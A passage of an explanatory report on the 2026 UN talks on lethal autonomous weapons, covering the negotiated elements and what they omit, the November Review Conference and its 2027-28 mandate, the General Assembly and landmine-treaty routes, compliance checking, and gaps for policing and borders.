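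Governments already interpret the phrase differently. Türkiye said the phrase does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorized beforehand. Russia accepts that human control is important, but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. Under the Russian reading, a general could satisfy the rule by setting a search area and then leaving the weapon unsupervised.

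### What the group left out

The elements do not prohibit weapons that target people. In a working paper for the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked for the draft to add such a ban, along with a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It was still asking for the ban in November. An army could therefore accept the elements in full and still put an automatic gun on the fuel depot's fence in wartime, if it could show that the gun complied with humanitarian law and that people had enough control over it.

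Human Rights Watch lists other cuts made to the text in the last week of talks and blames them on states including Russia and the United States. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Its scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law.

In the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explains that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in one paragraph of the draft, because treaties use that word. Changing it to "should" might have weakened duties that countries already had. He could satisfy neither side, so on 3 September he deleted the paragraph and suggested that future negotiators might take it up. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other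 things. Armenia was disappointed that the draft did not cover sales of autonomous weapons to other countries, or the danger that the weapons might end up with someone else.

The loss of "predictable" and "explainable" may matter less than it seems. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation thought engineers used the words in separate technical senses, and argued that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform a person's judgment. The requirement that a weapon's effects can be understood partly serves the same purpose. But in den Bosch had softened an earlier version of that requirement, because it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands a weapon. A commander who could have read the manual but didn't might still comply with the new wording.

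Despite these gaps, Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria found it well below its expectations, but told the September meeting that another round of discussion alone would not settle anything. That seems right about the largest disagreements, because the experts had already spent years on them and states mostly had still to decide whether to be bound.

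### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

Review Conferences take place every five years, so campaigners treated this one as the best chance to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to finish a protocol within a year.

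The conference stalled on its first day when Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and delegates had to meet informally. This account comes from Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an aggregator's article written before the talks ended. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) supports part of it, reporting that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. The final session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday. The procedural disputes kept the parties from reviewing how well countries were following the convention and its existing protocols, which is the usual purpose of a Review Conference.

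News reports differ on who resisted a treaty and how. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, adds Israel. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, while the United States did not support binding rules.

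These accounts are consistent if all three governments opposed binding rules but Russia did most of the obstructing. The list of opponents is probably incomplete, because Türkiye had said in September that it did not want a binding treaty and the November reports do not mention it. The United States may not have refused outright. According to Head Topics, it proposed spreading any negotiations over five years, and France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. The five-year timetable could be a sincere offer or a way to delay rules until the weapons are widespread.

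About 100 states wanted binding rules. LB.ua lists Ukraine among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, although Ukraine is at war and has reportedly tested such weapons. It may expect a protocol to permit the drones it needs, or it may want limits on Russia's drones.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The compromise depended on replacing the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations objected to it. Yeni Şafak reports the new word as "develop" and the Associated Press as "elaborate", probably two translations of the same term.

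The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews). It could also recommend a political declaration or guidelines that countries may ignore.

This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to produce only elements that might one day go into an instrument. It now has to produce the instrument itself and give an answer on its legal form, which it could previously avoid. But the parties decide by consensus, so the governments that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028. Refusing over a finished text might be more embarrassing, but they will also have had two years to weaken that text.

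Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". She conceded that people could view it favorably or unfavorably, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She added that the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and said that "the imperative to act remains". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The coalition also objected that delegates had shut campaigners and other observers out of many discussions.

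Nakamitsu is right that nobody has ruled out a treaty, but the critics have the stronger argument about time. Ukrainian specialists believe that Russia was already testing drones that pick their own targets in the summer of 2026. Two years is long enough for an army to move from trials to mass production, and governments find it harder to give up a weapon their soldiers already rely on.

### The General Assembly and the landmine precedent

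In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The Red Cross says 163 states backed it. The resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, but the vote shows how isolated the opponents are.

It is weaker evidence of support for a ban, because an "instrument" need not be binding and regulating a weapon is different from prohibiting it. Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 states that spoke in favor of a treaty in Geneva the following month. Part of the gap exists because about a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW. The rest probably reflects governments that like the idea of rules but have not committed to a treaty.

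In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. In its next resolution, in 2025, the Assembly urged the parties in Geneva to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation".

The Assembly could also start negotiations itself. It decides by vote, so a majority could call a conference open to all countries, and no single government could stop it. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named this as a possible way forward if the CCW failed.

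Campaigners point to the ban on anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. Those governments worked outside both the CCW and the General Assembly, so the case is a precedent for leaving the first but not for using the second. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* explained in 2021 that the idea was for willing countries to agree first and then put pressure on the others.

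The main objection is that the countries that matter most would stay away. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries joining it did not make the weapons. The treaty banning nuclear weapons supports their warning. A conference called by the General Assembly adopted it in 2017, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Autonomous drones differ in that far more countries can make them. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still keep these drones out of many armies and stop member countries from exporting them or their parts. It would do less to control ordinary computers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones. It also wouldn't reassure Finland or Ukraine, because Russia, their likely enemy, would not be bound by it.

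Governments may not have to choose between the two routes. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the CCW's tightened rules on mines but refused to join the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They are therefore bound by rules weaker than the ban, while other countries have accepted the ban itself. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. But opponents could use talks in one forum as a reason to do nothing in the other, as Russia already does when it calls other forums counterproductive.

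### Who would check compliance

The CCW has no inspectors. Under the elements, each country reviews the legality of its own weapons according to its own obligations. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires governments to share source code or training data. In den Bosch told delegates that he had cut one paragraph to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters". This comes close to letting countries certify their own weapons, even though an autonomous mode is easy to hide.

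A future protocol could require governments to disclose more without making armies publish their software. The mildest step would be to make each government list the autonomous weapons it has reviewed and describe the limits it has set on their use. Other countries could then at least compare a weapon's behaviour in war with its declared limits.

Sealed records would go further. Before a drone takes off, the launch station could record what the drone is to search for and whether it needs a person's approval to attack. A computer turns that record into a short code, called a hash, which the army deposits with a neutral body. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, so the deposit reveals no secrets. If someone later accuses the army of an unlawful attack, it can release the record, and investigators can compute the hash again and check that it matches the deposited one, which it won't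 if anyone has altered even one character.

This method suits drones that destroy themselves, because the record stays on the ground. It would not catch an army that failed to register a secret attack or entered false settings, and investigators would still need wreckage to expose those cases. But registering false settings for thousands of flights would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it. Deleting traceability from the elements was therefore a loss, because the word could have become the basis for a duty to keep records.

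### Police and borders

Even a strict protocol with good inspections would not cover most of the drones that Sharkey warned about, because the CCW deals with armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The protocol would therefore not cover drones used against a crowd at a border fence in peacetime, however many soldiers the government sent there.

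The table applies the elements to several cases, assuming that the parties turn them into a protocol without changing their scope.

| Case | Would the protocol apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone in a war searches for enemy tanks and attacks them | Yes | The system chooses its targets |
| An army's gun in a war fires by itself at people near a fence | Yes, but it would not be banned merely for targeting people | The elements contain no such ban |
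| A drone in a war chases a truck its pilot has marked | No | A person chose the target |
| Software lists people for officers to approve | No | It engages nobody itself |
| A border force's gun in peacetime fires by itself at people near a fence | No | There is no armed conflict |
| A police drone chooses which protesters to spray with pepper gel | No | There is no armed conflict, and the weapon is not meant to kill |

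Someone might dispute the reference to killing in the last row, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and less-lethal weapons occasionally kill. The conclusion for that row is the same either way, because there is no armed conflict.

Some governments and campaigners tried to keep a wider scope. Human Rights Watch supported a draft that referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), because this wording could include human rights law, which governs policing. Panama argued that humanitarian law is not the only law that applies even in war. In den Bosch's summary still refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, which may include some human rights law. Neither wording would cover a police force in peacetime, and the new mandate for 2027 and 2028 concerns humanitarian law.

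Policing has come up in New York instead, at the General Assembly's meeting in May 2025, which covered machines that take lives in policing as well as on the battlefield. In a speech that month, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked about the risks of using autonomous weapons for law enforcement. She wanted people to keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context". A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could cover police and border guards, because the Assembly is not tied to the law of war. Its drafters would have to say so explicitly and include weapons that only injure, or the treaty would again leave out the pepper-gel drone.

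Until then, human rights law and national rules are the only limits. They already forbid unnecessary force, but they contain little on whether software may choose whom to use it on. A rule against making autonomous weapons could have indirectly protected people at borders, because companies could not legally have built the weapons for guards to buy. But the elements no longer contain even a reference to design and development.
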